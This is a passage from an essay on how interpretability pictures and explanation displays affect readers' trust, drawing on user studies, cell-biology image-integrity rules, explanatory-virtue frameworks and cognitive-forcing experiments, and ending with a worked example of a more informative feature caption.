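| Kaufman and colleagues | Ratings of accuracy and willingness to rely on the model | Yes, in one experiment |
| Bhusal and colleagues | A rating of trust in each classification | Yes, but the maps changed as well |
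| *Can AI Help Explain AI?* | A rating of trust in each prediction | No, only the text varied |

These measures can give different results. Someone may follow a model's advice because it is usually right but still object to a bank using it. For this reason, Kaufman and colleagues used ratings of trust rather than agreement with the model's advice. Gaba and colleagues preferred a choice about money because people's ratings of their own trust often don't match their behaviour.

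Some explanation displays can raise trust in a model without giving people a good reason to trust it. The clearest cases are a detailed dashboard for an unfair model and a busy display that obscures bias. Displays can also lower trust in a bad model, and many have no measurable effect. The size of the problem outside the laboratory is unknown, because most participants judged a model they would never use and had little to lose by being wrong.

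None of these experiments measured belief in a claim about a network's internals. The closest were tests of understanding, which covered how a model uses its inputs. Kaufman and colleagues asked people which characteristic had most influenced a decision, and Collaris and colleagues asked which inputs had raised a predicted price. But the correct answers came from the same calculations as the displays, so someone who accurately read a false display would have received full marks. The tests therefore measured how well people read the displays and couldn't measure whether people can tell when one is wrong.

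Measuring people's trust in a model doesn't show whether they believe a claim about it. Believing a true claim can be a good reason to trust a model less, as with the invented X-ray network. People in the loan study who noticed the bias tended to trust the model less, and an experiment that recorded only their trust would have missed that they believed what the display showed.

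## Which practices give readers a reason to trust a picture?

A reader who sees a tidy feature dashboard usually can't tell how the authors chose it, whether they adjusted it, or what evidence would show that the label is wrong. Authors can supply much of this information, and journals can require it. No single practice is enough, because an unretouched picture may still have been chosen as the best of 10,000.

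### Saying how a picture was chosen

Medicine has a similar selection problem, since a photograph of a rash may show a common case or a very unusual one. *The IMAGE Statement*, a proposed guideline for clinical images, calls for authors to say whether a picture is typical, atypical, rare or especially illustrative, and to explain the choice where appropriate. In biology, *Community-developed checklists for publishing images and image analyses* calls for representative images and suggests showing several if specimens vary. Interpretability researchers could easily say how they chose their pictures too. From a line such as "We chose the clearest of 200 features", readers would know that the other 199 were less clear.

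A random sample of features is more informative than a hand-picked one because it shows how common readable features are. If authors draw 20 features at random and all 20 have readable examples, they can be 95% confident that at least 86% of the dictionary is readable, since 0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05. Twenty features picked for their readability show only that the dictionary contains at least 20 readable features. Hand-picked examples are still worth printing beside the random ones because they may best explain what a label means.

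Authors can spoil a random sample by redrawing it until they like the result. If half of all samples would look good, five draws give a 97% chance of at least one that does. Announcing a rule beforehand prevents this. For example, authors could commit to showing features 1 to 20, since the numbering of features in a sparse autoencoder is arbitrary.

Public access to every feature lets a sceptic search for counterexamples that the authors missed or left out. One researcher compared two features on Neuronpedia and noticed how they divided up the words beginning with "sta". But access helps only if somebody looks, and few readers will search through millions of features.

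### How cell-biology journals policed images

In 2002 Mike Rossner, managing editor of the Journal of Cell Biology, was preparing an accepted paper for publication when he noticed that someone had changed the intensity of one band in a Western blot, an image whose dark bands indicate particular proteins. The original data showed that the change affected the interpretation of the results, so the journal revoked its acceptance and began checking every image in every accepted paper.

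The journal's 2003 rules forbid authors to enhance, hide, move, remove or add any specific feature of an image. Authors may adjust brightness and contrast if they do so across the whole image and lose no information. They must mark the joins between different images and disclose any adjustment that changes some tones more than others. Editors look for violations by eye, using ordinary image software. Raising the contrast can reveal the edges of cells pasted in from another photograph, and a repeating texture suggests that someone copied background over a blemish.

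The blog post *See, But Don't Believe* quotes a news report that 25% of the journal's accepted papers had at least one image that broke the rules. That share reportedly held steady over four years of checks, so the rules don't seem to have changed what authors submitted. But most authors who broke the rules had done so innocently and could supply an acceptable image, so the checks let editors correct figures before publication.

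In *The Prevalence of Inappropriate Image Duplication in Biomedical Research Publications*, Bik, Casadevall and Fang (2016) searched 20,621 papers from 40 journals for images that had been wrongly used more than once. They found them in 3.8% of the papers, and at least half of these showed signs of deliberate manipulation. The Journal of Cell Biology had the lowest rate, 0.3%, and the highest was 12.4%. Bik and colleagues take the journal's low rate as a sign that its screening works. It probably does, but prestigious journals had fewer duplications in general, and authors with doubtful images may submit them to journals that don't check.

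The American Society for Microbiology (ASM) now checks images using both software and specialist staff. *ASM incorporates Imagetwin to address image duplication and preserve scientific accuracy* (Chaturvedi, Hibbard and colleagues, 2025) reports that 410 of 2,627 accepted manuscripts had image problems in a one-year trial. Most were unintentional, such as a placeholder left in by mistake, and only six manuscripts lost their acceptance. Resolving a problem took an average of 1.5 hours of staff time before publication and up to 10 hours afterwards. Chaturvedi and colleagues also conclude that duplication is no more common than in the 2016 survey, because they found it in 3.9% of manuscripts. But that figure is 248 cases out of 6,416 accepted manuscripts. Out of the 2,627 they say they screened, the rate would be 9.4%.

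Rules have achieved much less where enforcement is weak. *High prevalence of articles with image-related problems in animal studies* reports that 40% of the studies it examined on subarachnoid haemorrhage, a type of bleeding around the brain, had such problems and that publishers corrected few of them.

Interpretability researchers can't adopt this system unchanged. The ASM's software couldn't check graphs or line drawings, which include most feature maps and attribution graphs. Researchers also don't need to retouch a feature map, because rerunning the program with a different setting may produce a prettier one. The more useful rules are to treat everything alike, disclose adjustments and keep the original data. For example, if a dashboard shades each feature relative to its own maximum, a feature that never exceeds 0.5 looks as strong as one that reaches 50. A shared scale would prevent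 this, and publishing the numbers and settings would let others redraw the picture.

### Labels that can turn out to be wrong

An accurate picture may still accompany a claim that is too vague to test, such as "this feature relates to health", which would fit a very wide range of examples. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) draws on the philosophy of science to list "explanatory virtues", qualities that make an explanation more likely to be true. The paper was partly a response to a case in which two research teams published contradictory explanations of how the same model performs a task, though both looked valid.

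In this framework, an explanation of a network must make testable predictions and describe a chain of causes inside the model. Among explanations that do, Ayonrinde and Jaburi consider simplicity, fruitfulness and being hard to vary the most important virtues. They distinguish fruitfulness from accuracy:

accuracy = P(data used to make the explanation | explanation)

fruitfulness = P(data not available at the time | explanation)

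A precise label deserves more trust than a vague one when its predictions succeed, because wrong predictions would have lowered its score more. Suppose two labels lead to the same predictions about whether a feature will be active on each of ten new passages. Each prediction has a 90% probability of being right under the precise label, "drug dosages", but only 60% under the vague label, "health". If all ten are right, the labels score 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35 and 0.6¹⁰ ≈ 0.006, which favours the precise label by about 58 to 1. If three are wrong, the scores are about 0.0005 and 0.0018, which favours the vague label.

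An explanation is hard to vary if no small edit would improve its score, which is calculated by subtracting its complexity from the logarithm of its accuracy. If the dosage feature is also active on a few recipes, someone could change the label to "drug dosages and some recipes". The longer label fits the known examples better, but it improves the score only if the better fit outweighs the added complexity. Ayonrinde and Jaburi worry that explanations based on sparse autoencoders may be too easy to vary, because researchers can keep enlarging the dictionary and some features have little effect on the model's output.

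An explanation can correctly predict a model's outputs and still be wrong about how the model produces them. Two children can both answer that 6 × 7 is 42, one from memory and the other by adding six sevens. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) therefore count an explanation as faithful only to the extent that its intermediate steps match the model's activations at each layer.

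The framework rests on philosophical argument and case studies, not on evidence that explanations with more virtues have more often turned out to be true. The virtues can also conflict, and researchers have no agreed measure of simplicity. Fruitfulness is the easiest virtue to require of a published picture, because authors can fix a label before testing it on new passages. They would still need a randomised control, because a label for the "trainers" feature of an untrained network could pass the same test.

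### Making readers commit first

None of this helps a reader who only glances at the picture. Designers of decision aids have tried to interrupt quick judgements with techniques called cognitive forcing. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) showed people photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI offered suggestions with explanations, and it identified the right ingredient in 75% of the meals. Some participants saw the suggestions immediately. Others had to make their own choice, wait 30 seconds or click a button before seeing them. The analysis covered 199 people, some of whom worked without the AI.

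| | No AI | Explanation shown immediately | Cognitive forcing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chose the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Chose the right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Rated the system as complex, out of 5 | 3.19 | 2.64 | 2.95 |

Forcing reduced over-reliance by a quarter but didn't improve overall accuracy. When the AI was wrong, people in the forcing groups still did much worse than those who had never seen its advice. The AI was wrong on a quarter of the meals, so the figures imply that the forcing groups were slightly less accurate when it was right (roughly 67% compared with 72%). Making a choice first was not significantly better than waiting or clicking.

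Buçinca and colleagues report that people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most, but the evidence for this trade-off is mixed. People found the forcing designs more complex. They also gave them slightly lower ratings for trust and for wanting to use the system, but those differences were not significant. The evidence for the trade-off comes mainly from correlations, in which people who trusted or liked the system more did worse when it was wrong.

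Later results are also mixed. In a study of 373 people cited in *AI Watchdog* (2026), three forcing designs failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations about psychiatric patients' risk of violence, especially among people who don't enjoy effortful thinking. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), which is about AI-assisted writing, warns that too much disruption can increase mental load and reduce performance or trust. Making an explanation easier to check may work better. In five other studies cited in *AI Watchdog*, with 731 people in total, explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than working it out.

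A feature dashboard could combine the two ideas by hiding the label until the reader has made a guess, then offering a few new passages for testing both the guess and the label. Kim and colleagues similarly advise looking for a pattern before reading the label. But the forcing experiments measured reliance on a model's advice, so they don't show whether such a dashboard would improve people's judgement of claims about a network's internals.

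### Objections to stricter rules

Requiring a control for every picture would slow down researchers who are exploring a network, because they need to follow hunches and may not know what they are looking for until they find it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that a science may begin with someone "just cataloguing rocks", but argue that somebody has to build a theory eventually. A reasonable compromise is to let researchers explore with any pictures they like and require a control only when they publish a claim. They could still publish a picture without a control if they call it exploratory and say how they chose it.

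Fuller disclosure can also overwhelm readers. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) lists cognitive overload among the failings of AI explanations. True but unhelpful details can raise trust too, as the fullest dashboard for the unfair bar-exam model showed. Afroogh and colleagues would rather have experts verify a model's predictions than explain them to users. Such verification could show a hospital whether to rely on a model, but not whether the engineer is right about feature 812. For claims about a model's internals, authors can keep the caption short, put the tested claim first and link to the other details.

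A completed checklist may itself raise readers' trust without giving them a good reason for it. More than a thousand journals have endorsed the ARRIVE guidelines for reporting animal research, but adoption and enforcement have been limited. Some journals bought early image-screening software that, in one test, caught only 10 of 22 manipulations already found by eye. Rossner argued that using it was worse than doing nothing because it created a false sense of security.

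Checklist items are harder to treat as a formality if they require something another person can check, such as the result from a random network, rather than a tick beside "control performed". Researchers could also test captions by showing some readers a caption in which the random network did just as well as the trained one. If those readers believe the claim as much as other readers do, reporting the control isn't affecting their trust.

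### One caption, written twice

Captions often omit basic information. *Creating clear and informative image-based figures for scientific publications* examined 580 papers from leading journals in three fields and found that only 12% of the cell biology papers met all its criteria for clear images. Many didn't properly explain their colours or labels.

Suppose a figure shows passages in which words such as "offshore" and "undeclared" are shaded orange. A typical caption might be:

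> Feature 2071 detects tax evasion. The model has learned to recognise when people are hiding income.

A caption that gives readers better reasons for trust might be:

> Feature 2071 responds to passages about reducing tax, most reliably when someone is hiding income. Orange shows activation, on the same scale in every example. The top row shows the six strongest examples in 10 million passages. The bottom row shows the first six passages that activated the feature in a shuffled dataset. We inspected features 2001 to 2200 and chose this one because its examples were the clearest. We first labelled it "hiding income", then tested that label on 200 new passages. The feature was active on 46 of 50 about hiding income, 31 of 50 about lawful tax planning and 2 of 100 about other subjects. For comparison, we chose the closest match from 200 features of a copy of the model with random weights. It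 was active on 33, 30 and 6 passages in the same three groups. All passages came from English news and court reports. We have not tested whether the model uses feature 2071 to answer questions. The link below leads to every feature.

In this invented case, the authors had to change the label after the test because the feature was active on most of the passages about lawful tax planning. In the control, the random network's feature also separated tax from other subjects, presumably because the same words recur in passages about tax, so that separation is weak evidence of learning. The gap between 46 and 31 is better evidence, since the random network's feature was active about equally often on both kinds of tax passage.

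The second caption is much longer, but a reader who stops after its first sentence has still read a claim that the test supports. The short caption's first sentence is wrong about 31 of the 50 lawful passages.
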